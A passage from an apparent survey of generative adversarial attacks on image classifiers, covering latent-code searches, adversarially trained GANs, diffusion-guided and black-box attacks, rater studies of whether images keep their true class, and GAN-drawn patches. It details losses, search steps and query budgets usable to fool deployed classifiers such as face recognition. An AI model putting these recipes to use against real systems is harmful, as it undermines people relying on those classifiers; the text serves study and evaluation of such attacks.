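5. If f answers with the target class, keep the picture. Otherwise, start again with a new random code.

Step 3 needs the classifier's parameters, so this is a white-box attack. The loss is L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the three terms are:

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)), which is small when the attacked classifier gives the target class a high probability.
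- L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), where m is the number of entries in the code. Each entry may move by up to ε from its random starting value for free, and pays for any movement beyond that.
- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)), which is small when a second classifier c still recognises the source class. This is the auxiliary classifier from the GAN's training.

L₁ resembles a noise limit, but it applies to the code instead of the pixels, and the starting code is random. It is included to keep the pictures varied, because without it every search for a given class might end at the same picture.

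L₂ is meant to keep the image's true class from changing. It works only if c and f make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesize. If both classifiers mistake the same smudge for a 3, L₂ does not help.

### A worked example

Suppose the attacker wants the generator to produce a 3 that the classifier labels as an 8. This example uses the weights that Song and colleagues used for photographs of house numbers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 100, with ε = 0.01. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

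At the random starting code, f gives "8" a probability of 0.01 and c gives "3" a probability of 0.99. By the end of the search, half the code's entries have moved by 0.03 and the others by less than 0.01. L₁ is therefore half of 0.02, or 0.01. The last row of the table shows a different code, equally far from the start, where the open side of the 3 has closed and the picture has begun to look like an 8.

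| Code | f's probability of "8" | c's probability of "3" | L₀ | 100 × L₁ | 100 × L₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0 | 1.01 | 5.61 |
| End of the search | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 2.73 |
| The 3 has become an 8 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 10.54 | 11.54 |

The search has halved the total, almost entirely by lowering L₀. At the code in the last row, f classifies the image as "8" with even more confidence, but that label is becoming correct. The second classifier's drop from 0.99 to 0.90 adds more than 9 to the loss, while lowering L₀ can subtract at most 4.61, which strongly pushes the search away from such codes.

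In their MNIST experiments, however, Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero. Without the L₂ column in the table, the code that draws a real 8 has a lower loss than the successful attack. Keeping the image in its true class therefore depends on the generator following its label, and the penalty on moving far from the starting point helps. Crowd workers checked the results afterwards.

### Adding noise to a generated picture

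Song and colleagues also tried a hybrid, which replaces the generated picture with

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

τ is a list with one number for each value in the picture. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the noise never changes a value by more than ε_attack. The search adjusts z and τ together. The limit ε_attack was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for house numbers and faces.

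The hybrid attack includes ordinary noise attacks as a special case. Replacing the generator with a numbered list of test photographs, fixing z, and dropping L₂ leaves a search for bounded noise on a photograph, much as in PGD. The hybrid assumes that the generator produces an image of the intended class and that the noise is too small to change that class. The second assumption is weaker on MNIST, where 0.3 is a large change.

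### Why can a small change to the code be enough?

Song and colleagues explain their attack by adapting an older argument about noise. In that argument, a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score s(x), which is nearly linear in the pixel values: s(x) ≈ w·x + b. An attacker who moves each of the n pixel values by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, changes the score by about ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the weights are typically about 1 in size, the change is about ε·n, which can be large even for a tiny ε because an image has so many pixel values.

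The argument for codes has the same form. Suppose the score is nearly linear in the code, s(g(z, y)) ≈ w_g·z + b_g. Shifting each of the m entries by ε · sign(w_g) then changes the score by about ε·m times the average size of the weights. With 100 entries, weights of 0.5 and shifts of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, enough to take a score from −2 to +3 and reverse the answer.

This argument assumes that the generator is ideal, turning every possible code into a realistic picture of the requested class, and that the classifier labels the starting picture correctly. Under these assumptions, if the classifier's answer reverses, the new answer must be wrong.

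But the argument shows only how small responses to the code can add up. It doesn't explain why the classifier has these responses, which is the most important part. With an ideal generator, the true class is the same for every code, so a good classifier's score should not change much, and the weights w_g could all be close to zero. The argument assumes that they are not, which means assuming that the classifier already responds to features that don't determine the class. A code also has far fewer entries than a picture has pixel values, so each entry needs more influence. That is plausible, since a single entry might change the thickness of every stroke in a digit.

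### What goes wrong with an imperfect generator?

When a real generator produces a picture that the classifier labels differently from the request, either of them may be at fault. Song and colleagues argue that it is more likely to be the classifier. They prove a bound for a random linear function with m inputs and n outputs, whose weights are independent and no larger than K. If no input moves by more than ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

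εKm + 4εK √( m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n )

The bound is lower for networks with fewer inputs and more outputs. A generator has few inputs (the code) and many outputs (the pixels), and the reverse is true of a classifier. So a small change in the code should change the picture only slightly, but a small change in the picture may change the classifier's scores a lot.

They describe their assumptions as relatively strong and don't prove that the result extends to non-linear networks. The weights of a trained generator are also unlikely to be independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to change together. A more basic problem is that the bound applies to the average change over all pixels. Closing the open side of a 3 to make an 8 changes only a small part of the image, so the average can be small even when the true class has changed.

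Attackers also search for pictures that the classifier labels differently from the digit the generator was supposed to draw, so the generator's mistakes are more common among their results than among its pictures in general. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in 20 of 1,000 pictures, and the classifier correctly identifies the digits actually drawn in those 20. If the classifier mislabels 10 of the other 980, then 20 of the 30 disagreements come from the generator's mistakes, even though it draws the right digit 98% of the time.

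Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) found a milder version of this effect in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They took images from an ordinary generator and kept those that the classifier assigned to a class other than the one requested. Only 66% of the images they kept truly belonged to the requested class.

### Training the generator itself to deceive

Song's method needs a new search for every picture. Dunn and colleagues instead changed the generator's parameters so that almost any random code would produce an adversarial picture. They report that this is 400 to 2,000 times faster than earlier work.

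One method starts with a trained GAN that accepts a class label and continues its training with an extra loss, while leaving the classifier unchanged. For an untargeted attack, this loss is the classifier's score for the requested class minus its highest score for any other class, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong.

Simply adding the extra loss to the ordinary GAN loss ruined the training. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients and found that they came to point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards deception was a step away from realism. They used three remedies:

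- They trained the generator on realism alone first, which made the later conflict much weaker.
- They multiplied the two losses instead of adding them, after passing each through a function s that flattens out at low values: s(l) = 1 + exp(l) for l ≤ 0, and 2 + l otherwise. If the extra loss falls from 5 to 4, its factor drops from 7 to 6, a clear gain. If it falls from −5 to −6, its factor only drops from 1.007 to 1.002. Once a picture fools the classifier, the generator gains almost nothing by fooling it more thoroughly.
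- At each training step, they used the combined loss only with a set probability and the ordinary GAN loss the rest of the time. A lower probability gives more realistic pictures but fewer successful attacks.

This attack doesn't start from a real image. In ten generated digits that looked similar to the training set, at least one pixel differed by about 0.84 from the nearest training image, while a typical noise limit for such digits is about 0.1. The label input and the ordinary GAN loss are supposed to preserve the true class, and Dunn and colleagues paid crowd workers to check this. They counted any recognisable picture, even an unrealistic one, which was a looser standard than Song's.

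Even without a noise limit, the attack did not work for every pair of classes. In the 100 seconds allowed, the generator produced no image of a 0 that the classifier labeled "1".

### Changing chosen features

A small shift in a GAN's latent code can change many things in the picture at once. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) criticise Song's method for this lack of control and say it can produce unrealistic pictures. They used StyleGAN, a generator that separates kinds of variation. Its first part turns the latent code into style variables, which control the picture at different scales. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the top layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the bottom layers the colours and materials. Separate noise variables control fine details.

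The attack resembles PGD, but it acts on these variables instead of on pixels:

y ← y − ε · sign(∇_y J(F(g(y, η)), T))

Here y stands for the style variables (earlier it stood for the label), η for the noise variables, F for the classifier, and J for its loss with respect to a target class T. An analogous rule updates η. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues set T to the class to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability, which worked better than moving away from the correct class. Untargeted attacks usually took 2 to 10 updates to fool the classifier, and targeted attacks took 3 to 15. Unlike PGD, the attack has no projection step, and no norm limits the change in the final image.

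The attacker can start from a random generated picture or a real photograph. To use a photograph, they first search for the style and noise variables that reproduce it as closely as possible. Any differences between the photograph and this reproduction carry over to the adversarial image.

The attack preserves the true class mainly by stopping after a few small steps. A generator trained only on bedrooms also tends to keep producing bedrooms, whatever its style variables. This safeguard is missing from the experiment on classifying faces as male or female, because the face generator covers both classes and takes no label. Style changes can be large and sometimes add or remove objects, so limiting the number of steps is a weak guarantee on its own. Changes to the noise variables are safer because they leave the overall composition intact.

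### Searching without the classifier's parameters

All these whole-picture attacks need the classifier's gradient. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, instead assume the attacker can submit pictures but sees only the top label, with no probabilities. Their method, Latent-HSJA, needs two real photographs. In their main experiment, these show two different people, and the attacker tries to make a picture that looks like the first person (the source) but that a face-recognition model labels as the second (the target).

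1. An encoder network converts both photographs into codes for StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN.
2. The search starts at the target person's code, whose picture already gets the target label.
3. It moves towards the source person's code until the label is about to change, and finds this border by repeatedly halving the distance.
4. It submits slightly varied pictures near the border to estimate which direction leads back into the target label's region, and uses this to find a point closer to the source.
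5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the allowance of submissions runs out.

In symbols, the search minimises ‖w_source − w_adv‖₂ while requiring F(G(w_adv)) to equal the target label. Steps 3 and 4 come from HopSkipJump, an earlier attack that applies them to pixels.

Na and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 submissions per picture. They give one commercial service's price as a tenth of a cent per submission, so the maximum would cost $20 per picture.

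Their attack success rate is always 100%, because the search never leaves the target label's region. A 100% rate doesn't show that the attack has worked, since the starting picture really does show the target person, so its label is correct. The picture becomes an adversarial example only once people would recognise the source person instead. Its true class therefore depends on how close the search gets to the source photograph's code, and on how well the encoder captured that photograph. Working with codes helps most when few submissions are available. On a model that labels faces as male or female, an automatic similarity score after 500 submissions was 0.77, against 0.55 for the pixel version. After 20,000 submissions, the pixel version scored higher, at 0.89 against 0.83.

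### Diffusion: starting from a real photograph

Attacks built on diffusion models usually leave the model's parameters unchanged. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists eighteen diffusion attacks on image models and describes the diffusion model as frozen in fourteen of them. An attacker can therefore download a model that someone else trained at great expense and use it as is.

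Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced DiffAttack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. The survey calls it the first attack of this type. DiffAttack uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that follows a text prompt and works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. The attack starts from a real photograph and applies DDIM inversion. A diffusion model can be run without randomness, so DDIM inversion can run the steps backwards, from the photograph to a partly noisy latent. Denoising this latent gives back nearly the same photograph.

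The attacker changes the noisy latent instead of the photograph, then denoises it and passes the result to a classifier that they have access to. The aim is for the finished picture to transfer to other classifiers. The loss has three parts:

L = α · L_attack + β · L_transfer + γ · L_structure

L_attack rewards wrong answers from the classifier. L_transfer uses the diffusion model's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture relates to the words of the prompt. The prompt is the name of the true class, so for a photograph of a dog, the map for "dog" is normally strongest over the dog. DiffAttack minimises the variance of the map, which spreads the attention evenly over the picture. The idea is that the diffusion model has also learned to recognise objects, so a change that disrupts its recognition may also cause errors in classifiers the attacker has never seen.

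L_structure preserves the layout by penalising the squared difference between the picture's self-attention maps, which record how its parts relate to each other, and those of an unchanged copy. The attacker also inverts the photograph only part of the way. A diffusion model settles the layout in its early denoising steps and adds detail in later ones, so later changes mostly affect detail.

The starting photograph, the partial inversion and L_structure all help to preserve the true class, but L_transfer works against this. If a diffusion model recognises objects somewhat as people do, a picture in which it can no longer detect the dog may also look less clearly like a dog to people. Two later methods, ACA and APA, also use a diffusion model to alter a given photograph.

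### Diffusion: guiding the denoising

An attacker can also interfere at every denoising step. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, set out the general form, which comes from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. Normally, each step draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. The attack shifts the mean:

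μ_new = μ + (c/T) · Σ · g

Here T is the number of steps, c sets the strength of the attack, and g is the direction that raises the target class's log-probability. Classifiers work poorly on half-finished, noisy pictures, so the attacker computes g from the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture. At each step, the diffusion model steers the picture towards realistic ones, and g shifts it towards the target class.

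*AdvDiff* (2023) uses this kind of guidance to generate pictures without starting from a photograph. It also adjusts the random noise from which generation begins. As in Song's attack, the class label given to the diffusion model keeps the picture showing the true class. The paper argues that earlier diffusion attacks, which applied PGD-like changes at every step, produced relatively low-quality pictures.

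NatADiff, a 2025 method by Collins and colleagues, also starts from noise. Chen, Cheng and colleagues write that its text prompt names both the true class and the target class, and that a classifier guides the denoising. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that the method is meant to produce pictures in the region where the two classes meet, and that these pictures resemble natural images that classifiers get wrong. The pictures are less certain to show their true class than those from AdvDiff, because the prompt itself introduces features of the wrong class, and people may also disagree about the label of a picture that is half dog and half wolf.

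### Two methods from 2026

Computing gradients through many denoising steps normally means storing the intermediate results of each one, so the memory needed grows with the number of steps. Earlier attacks therefore often changed the latent only near the end of the process, for example in the last tenth. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, found a way to avoid this. They start from a real photograph and process two copies of it side by side, using each copy to update the other:

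u = a · z₁ + b · e(z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the latents of the two copies, and e is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. The program can recover z₁ exactly from u and z₂, as (u − b · e(z₂)) / a. It can therefore recompute earlier steps instead of storing them, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

IDATA also changes only the low frequencies of the latent, which are its broad variations rather than its fine detail. Pan and colleagues describe these frequencies as semantically stable, and say that this restriction avoids visible noise and improves transfer. Whether it protects the true class is less clear, since by their account the low frequencies also carry an object's shape. The starting photograph probably does more to preserve the class, though it has less influence when the attack goes back through more steps.

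The method of Chen, Cheng and colleagues is a black-box attack that submits pictures to the target itself, so it doesn't depend on transfer from another classifier. It inverts a real photograph, as DiffAttack does, but estimates the direction g at each denoising step from the target's published probabilities. One of the six estimators they tried uses

g ≈ (1/q) Σₖ [ S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x − ηuₖ) ] / (2η) · uₖ

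where S is the log-probability of the target class and each uₖ is one of q random directions. The formula tries a small step forwards and backwards along each direction, and gives more weight to directions in which S changes more. The target class is whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability. In the main experiment, the attack used 720 submissions per picture, far fewer than the 20,000 that Na and colleagues allowed, but it needs probabilities where Latent-HSJA needs only labels.

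The starting photograph and a prompt naming its class preserve the true class. Each update to the latent also has a size limit, although the finished picture has none. The paper describes two ways to strengthen the attack. Adaptive-target guidance adds a second prompt for the strongest wrong class. It needs only one extra submission per step, but at high strength it can introduce visible features of that class. Target-search guidance searches for a more effective prompt within a small distance of the original, which largely preserves picture quality but takes many more submissions.

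## How often do generated images fool a classifier while people still see the right class?

A generated picture is an adversarial example only if the classifier gives a wrong answer and people see the class that the attacker intended. A computer can check the classifier's answer, but researchers have to ask people what they see or assume that the generator produced an image of the intended class.

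A generated image that seems to fool a classifier may not look like the right class to people. Na and colleagues generated 80,000 random faces, without any attack, and gave them to a model trained to recognise 307 people. For 305 of those people, the model matched at least one face to that person, and for 288 it did so with more than 50% confidence. Na and colleagues note that these faces aren't suitable as adversarial examples, because a face that the model takes for a certain person may look like that person. Dunn and colleagues cite an attack on handwritten digits by Sharif and colleagues that fooled a defended classifier 8.34% of the time. The rate was 0.83% when counting only the digits that people could probably read.

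### Five raters and a majority vote

Song and colleagues hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater saw ten pictures at a time, with a button for every possible label and an "N/A" button for pictures that weren't legitimate or didn't belong to any class. Five people labelled each picture, and their majority vote counted as its true class. On real MNIST digits, the vote matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time, so careless clicking probably explains little of the disagreement over generated digits. They chose digits and male or female faces partly because raters find them less ambiguous than, for example, the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

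A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. If each rater has a 70% chance of reading a smudged digit as a 3, at least three out of five will choose "3" about 84% of the time, and the picture will pass even though three people in ten misread it. Song and colleagues report that all five raters agreed on somewhat more than 40 to 50% of the generated pictures, depending on the dataset, so at least one rater disagreed with the others on roughly half of them.

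### The results of 2018

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified defences for MNIST, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. A certified defence comes with a proof that, on certain pictures, no noise within a stated limit, here 0.1 in L-infinity, can change the classifier's answer. For each digit and each defence, they used the generator to make 1,000 untargeted adversarial pictures with no added noise.

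Raters saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures made to fool Raghunathan's defence and in 88.8% of those made to fool Kolter and Wong's. According to the defences' proofs, noise within the limit could fool the classifier on at most 35.0% of pictures with Raghunathan's defence and 5.8% with Kolter and Wong's.

Raters confirmed the intended digit least often when it was a 1, in only 48.3% of the pictures made against the first defence and 57.3% of those made against the second. The next-lowest digit, 7, reached about 81% against both, and the nine digits other than 1 averaged 90.8% and 92.3%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a 1 is little more than a single stroke, so there are few ways to change it without drawing something else. The MNIST attack also ran without the loss term meant to keep each picture in its intended class.

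The other tests used classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures to learn to resist them. Song and colleagues made 100 pictures for each pair of an intended class and a wrong target class, and again asked raters for the true class. The table compares the success rates of these pictures with those of attacks that add small noise to real pictures.

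| Adversarially trained classifier | Small noise on real pictures | Generated pictures | Generated pictures plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA faces (male or female) | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The house-number classifier was easy to fool, since small noise already fooled it more than half the time. The results for faces are less precise than the others because they cover only two pairs of classes, male to female and female to male. With 100 pictures per pair, each rate has a margin of error of around four percentage points, so the apparent harm from adding noise to the faces could be due to chance.

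### A share of what?

The 88.8% and the proven maximum of 5.8% are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. Song's search restarts until the classifier gives a wrong answer, so every picture shown to the raters had already fooled it. Raters still saw the intended class in 88.8% of those pictures. The 5.8% is the maximum for PGD's success rate, which is the share of test pictures on which the attack works.

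Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 searches and 300 of them produce a picture that fools the classifier. Raters see the intended digit in 260 of those pictures. The success rate by Song's measure is 260 out of 300, or 87%, but the rate across all 1,000 searches is 26%. Song and colleagues don't report how many searches failed, so readers can't convert between the two rates.

The comparison looks very different if noise attacks are also judged only on the pictures that fool the classifier. Kolter and Wong's proof leaves 5.8% of pictures unprotected. A noise attack that worked on half of these would fool the classifier on 2.9% of all pictures. If raters saw only those pictures, almost all raters would still see the right digit, because noise of 0.1 does little to obscure one, and the attack would have a "success rate" close to 100%.

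Song and colleagues warn against comparing their rates for adversarially trained models directly with those of PGD, because the PGD attacks were untargeted and limited to small changes. The rates also have different denominators, which is a more serious problem because it would remain even if the PGD attack were targeted and allowed larger changes.

Song's 88.8% estimates how often people still see the right class in a picture that fools the classifier. This is useful because an attacker with the classifier's parameters can automatically discard the pictures from failed searches, losing only computing time, but can't automatically tell which pictures have lost their class. For a defender, it would be more useful to know how many searches the attacker needs for each picture that fools the classifier and keeps its class.

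Song and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates still hold. A certificate covers noise of up to 0.1 on a given picture, and a new drawing of a digit normally differs from that picture by much more. Attacks using ordinary noise can also succeed more often than the certified rates when the noise limit is raised. PGD succeeded on 86.0% of pictures against Raghunathan's defence with a limit of 0.31, and on 83.5% against Kolter and Wong's with a limit of 0.2.

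### Harder classifiers lead to worse pictures

Dunn and colleagues also attacked Kolter and Wong's certified network, using a generator trained to fool it. Like Song, they kept only the pictures that fooled the network, so the two success rates measure the same thing. In the untargeted attack, raters confirmed the intended digit in 80% of the pictures, compared with 90% for an undefended network.

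A classifier that is harder to fool can lower this kind of rate. A generator trained to fool it has to move further from ordinary digits, so more of its images stop looking like the digit requested. This would be a real benefit of the defence, even though every image counted in the rate fools the classifier.

Song's 88.8% and Dunn's 80% concern the same defence, but they don't show which attack is better. Dunn and colleagues collected 100 judgements for each combination of intended and target digit and seem to have counted them individually, whereas Song used majority votes, which can still be correct when one or two raters per picture make a mistake. Dunn's rule of accepting any recognisable digit, however unrealistic, should have raised their rate. Dunn and colleagues also rejected about 10% of the raters' work because the rater had failed a test of whether they had read the instructions,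 and included pictures with known labels to catch wrong answers.

The study covered only handwritten digits and, to save money, only one of the five certified networks that Dunn and colleagues attacked. Still, some others did less. Dunn and colleagues criticise a similar attack by Wang and colleagues for assuming that every generated picture keeps its class. Dunn and colleagues' own results make that assumption hard to believe.

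### Do the pictures fool other classifiers?

Song and colleagues also measured transfer by giving five other models the MNIST pictures that were made against Mądry's adversarially trained network and that raters had confirmed. The table shows how often each model was right.

| Model | Real test digits | Generated pictures | Generated pictures plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's network, without adversarial training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
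| ResNet, without adversarial training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, with adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Certified defence of Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Certified defence of Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

These figures are easier to interpret than the success rates because people had confirmed the class of every picture and the figures include the failures. Accuracy fell most for Kolter and Wong's defence, from 98.2% to 63.0% with noise added. Without the noise, accuracy fell by only 4 to 7 percentage points for the three uncertified models, but by 14 and 19 points for the two certified ones. A certificate against small noise therefore gave no protection from transferred pictures and may have come with a weakness to them.

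The noise in this test could reach 0.3, three times the certificates' limit, and noise of that size on real digits might transfer well by itself. Song and colleagues didn't test that, so the results don't show how much the generated drawing contributes to the larger drops. They also didn't test the models on ordinary pictures from the same generator. Some of the loss of 4 to 7 points may occur because generated digits differ slightly from real ones, even without a search for harmful ones.

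Dunn and colleagues ran a larger transfer test, with about 20,000 untargeted pictures made against each of six digit classifiers. The other five classifiers disagreed with the requested digit on 1.3% to 67.8% of the pictures, depending on which classifier was attacked and which was tested. For the pictures made against Kolter and Wong's network, the rates were 9.0%, 16.8%, 18.4%, 20.2% and 60.7%.

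The missing rater check matters a lot here, because raters in the user study confirmed only 80% of this generator's pictures. If the other 20% show a different digit or none, a classifier that makes no mistakes will still disagree with the requested digit about 20% of the time. This figure is rough, and the 9.0% rate suggests that raters rejected some pictures in which a classifier still found the requested digit. Only the 60.7% rate is clearly too high to explain this way. It belongs to a classifier that also disagreed with the requested digit on 48.0% of the pictures made against the undefended network. The other four certified classifiers disagreed on fewer than 3% of those pictures, so this one seems to handle generated digits badly in general.

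### From digits to ImageNet

When researchers moved to ordinary photographs, they could more easily show that the classifier was fooled, but it was harder to check the true class. Dunn and colleagues took BigGAN, a public generator for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and continued its training against the classifier ResNet-152. Within 40 training steps, the classifier gave more than 99% of the pictures a label other than the class requested from the generator. Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, were much harder. They typically needed around 100 steps before the classifier gave that label to more than 10% of the pictures.

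No raters looked at these pictures. The only evidence of their quality is the Inception score, an automatic measure that rises when a standard classifier finds a clear object in each picture and a variety of objects overall. The score typically dropped from 70 to 12. Many pictures may no longer have shown the requested object, but the pictures might also have fooled the classifier used to compute the score. The 99% is how often the classifier's label differed from the class requested from the generator, and it is unknown how many of those pictures were true adversarial examples.

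Diffusion attacks usually start from a real photograph, so the correct class of the resulting image is more certain. The standard test set contains 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Two groups used it in 2026 with the same eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention).

To test transfer, Pan and colleagues made each picture using the parameters of one classifier and tried it on the other ten. They tested their own method, IDATA, alongside DiffAttack (2023), VENOM (2025) and DiffAdvMAP (2025). The table shows the average share of wrong answers on those ten classifiers.

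| Attack | Made on ResNet-50 | Made on Inception v3 | Made on Swin-B | Made on Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 11.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| DiffAttack | 60.9% | 34.6% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| VENOM | 55.6% | 36.1% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| DiffAdvMAP | 60.9% | 36.4% | 62.2% | 50.7% |
| IDATA | 62.7% | 37.6% | 65.0% | 56.6% |

The averages in the Inception v3 column differ from the paper's. For IDATA, the paper gives 43.0%, but its results for the ten unseen classifiers average 37.6%. The paper's figure is higher because it mistakenly includes Inception v3 itself, which IDATA had full access to and fooled 97.2% of the time. The same mistake raises the other attacks' averages in that column, so it doesn't change the order of the attacks.

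The classifiers already mislabel about a tenth of the original photographs, which accounts for about ten percentage points of each attack's success rate. Assuming those photographs stay mislabelled, IDATA fooled the classifiers on about 58%, 31%, 61% and 52% of the photographs they had originally labelled correctly. It beat the three-year-old DiffAttack by only two to four points in each column, which is a small gain on 1,000 photographs. The choice of classifier used to generate the images affected the success rate far more than the choice between these two attacks.

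An attacker who can submit pictures to the target does better than one who relies on transfer. A 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues, which uses the probabilities the target returns, lowered the average accuracy of the eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1% with up to 720 submissions per picture, so about 86% of the right answers became wrong. Guiding the diffusion model towards the wrong class with the highest probability lowered the average further, to 6.1%. Individual accuracies ranged from 1.7% for the larger MLP-Mixer to 12.0% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The best transfer attack in the same comparison, a version of APA, lowered accuracy to 17.7%.

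Chen and colleagues also adapted Na's Latent-HSJA, which has a success rate of 100% by design, to a diffusion model and used it to attack ResNet-50. But the classifier still labelled 37.9% of the finished pictures correctly after 360 submissions per picture, and 45.2% after 7,200. The search ends right on the border between two labels, so the slight rounding of pixel values when a picture is saved as an ordinary image file was enough to bring back the original label for many pictures. More submissions made the problem worse because they moved the pictures closer to the original photographs.

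### Who checks the class of a photograph?

All these ImageNet rates are calculated using the starting photograph's label as the true class of the altered picture. Pan and colleagues support this with two automatic measures, LPIPS and FID, and no human raters. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look, and FID compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of real ones. Neither tests whether a particular picture still shows a particular object. Chen and colleagues likewise use FID alongside accuracy. In their 2026 survey of diffusion attacks on text and images, Alotaibi and Ahmed propose five criteria for evaluating an attack, but none is whether people still see the true class.

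The assumption is probably close to true for most attacks that start from a photograph, since their pictures stay near the originals by these measures. It is weakest for the strongest version of Chen's attack, whose guidance can add features of the wrong class, so part of the drop from 12.1% to 6.1% may come from pictures whose class has become unclear.

Chen and colleagues also tested NatADiff, which doesn't start from a labeled photograph. On average, the eleven classifiers gave the requested label to 34.3% of its pictures. The other 65.7% includes pictures that fooled the classifier, but it may also include some in which the diffusion model failed to draw the requested object. Such failures are a real possibility because NatADiff uses a two-class prompt. Dunn's BigGAN experiment has the same ambiguity.

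Song's check would be difficult to repeat on ImageNet because raters would have to choose among 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, instead of ten digits. Asking "Does this picture show a beagle?" would be easier, but raters would need to know what a beagle looks like, and the question may encourage them to say yes. Researchers could measure how often raters reject a correct label by including some of the original photographs without saying which pictures were altered.

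The problem is worse for finer categories. Pan and colleagues also used IDATA to attack classifiers of bird species. Unseen models misclassified its images at average rates of 69.9% to 84.0%, higher than any it reached on ImageNet. These classifiers already mislabelled 22.4% of the original photographs. Two species may differ only in the colour of a wing bar or the shape of a beak, which a diffusion model can easily redraw. Few online workers could tell whether the altered bird still belongs to the same species.

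## What changes when a generative network draws the patch?

An attacker can combine the two approaches by letting a generator draw the patch and pasting the result into an ordinary photograph. The pasting rule stays the same, but the generator's output G(z) replaces the pattern δ:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ G(z)

As in Song's attack, the attacker changes the latent code z instead of the pixels. A patch of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, while the codes in the attacks below have between 120 and 512. The search therefore covers far fewer patterns, but most of them look like something the generator has learned to draw. This produces a naturalistic patch, which looks like an ordinary object or picture.

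A badly drawn patch harms the attack less than a badly drawn whole image, because the rest of the photograph still shows the original object. But if the target class is "artichoke" and the generator draws an artichoke in the patch, the classifier's answer of "artichoke" is no longer clearly wrong.

### Training a generator for the purpose

The early methods trained a GAN specifically to make patches. One was PS-GAN, a 2019 method by Liu and colleagues, described in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022). Its generator redraws an existing patch to fool the classifier, while a discriminator keeps the patch realistic. An attention model places the patch where it will affect the classifier's answer most. According to *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*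 (Doan, Xue and colleagues, 2021), PS-GAN is untargeted, needs a new patch for each image, and may cover the main object, so part of its success may come from hiding what the classifier is supposed to recognise.

Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020), in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, cut the training data to one photograph. Their method, AIP, also puts the patch where the classifier is most sensitive. It then trains a series of generators, each paired with a discriminator, starting with a tiny, coarse version of the patch and adding detail at each larger scale. The discriminator sees the patch together with its surroundings, so the generator has to match the background. The loss at each scale is

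L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_rec + γ · L_tv

L_adv rewards wrong answers, L_GAN rewards patches that the discriminator accepts, L_rec penalises distance from the original pixels, and L_tv is the total variation penalty.

Luo and colleagues tested AIP on 100 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of ten classes, with 1,000 patches per picture. Patches made with access to Inception v3's parameters caused it to misclassify the pictures 99.6% of the time. The same patches fooled GoogLeNet (99.3%), MobileNetV2 (90.5%), MNASNet (83.7%) and a MobileNetV2 trained to resist small noise (79.5%).

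These transfer rates are surprisingly high, and surprisingly even. On GoogLeNet, every class scored between 99.19% and 99.36%, from zebras to street signs, although a single resistant picture among the ten could have cost its class up to ten points. The paper doesn't say how often a plain square in the same place would cause an error, so covering the object may explain part of the result. (The same group later called its method IAP. It has no connection with Dutta and Zhang's attack of that name, which doesn't use a generator.)

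### Searching a generator that already exists

Doan and colleagues separated learning to draw from learning to deceive. They trained a GAN on 945 pictures of flowers from the web, with no attack in mind, and then left its parameters alone. Their attack, TnT, looks for a flower that happens to fool the classifier:

1. Draw a random code of 128 numbers and a batch of photographs.
2. Generate a flower, cut away its background, and paste it into the lower right corner of each photograph.
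3. Compute the loss for the target class, minus a weighted loss for the true class.
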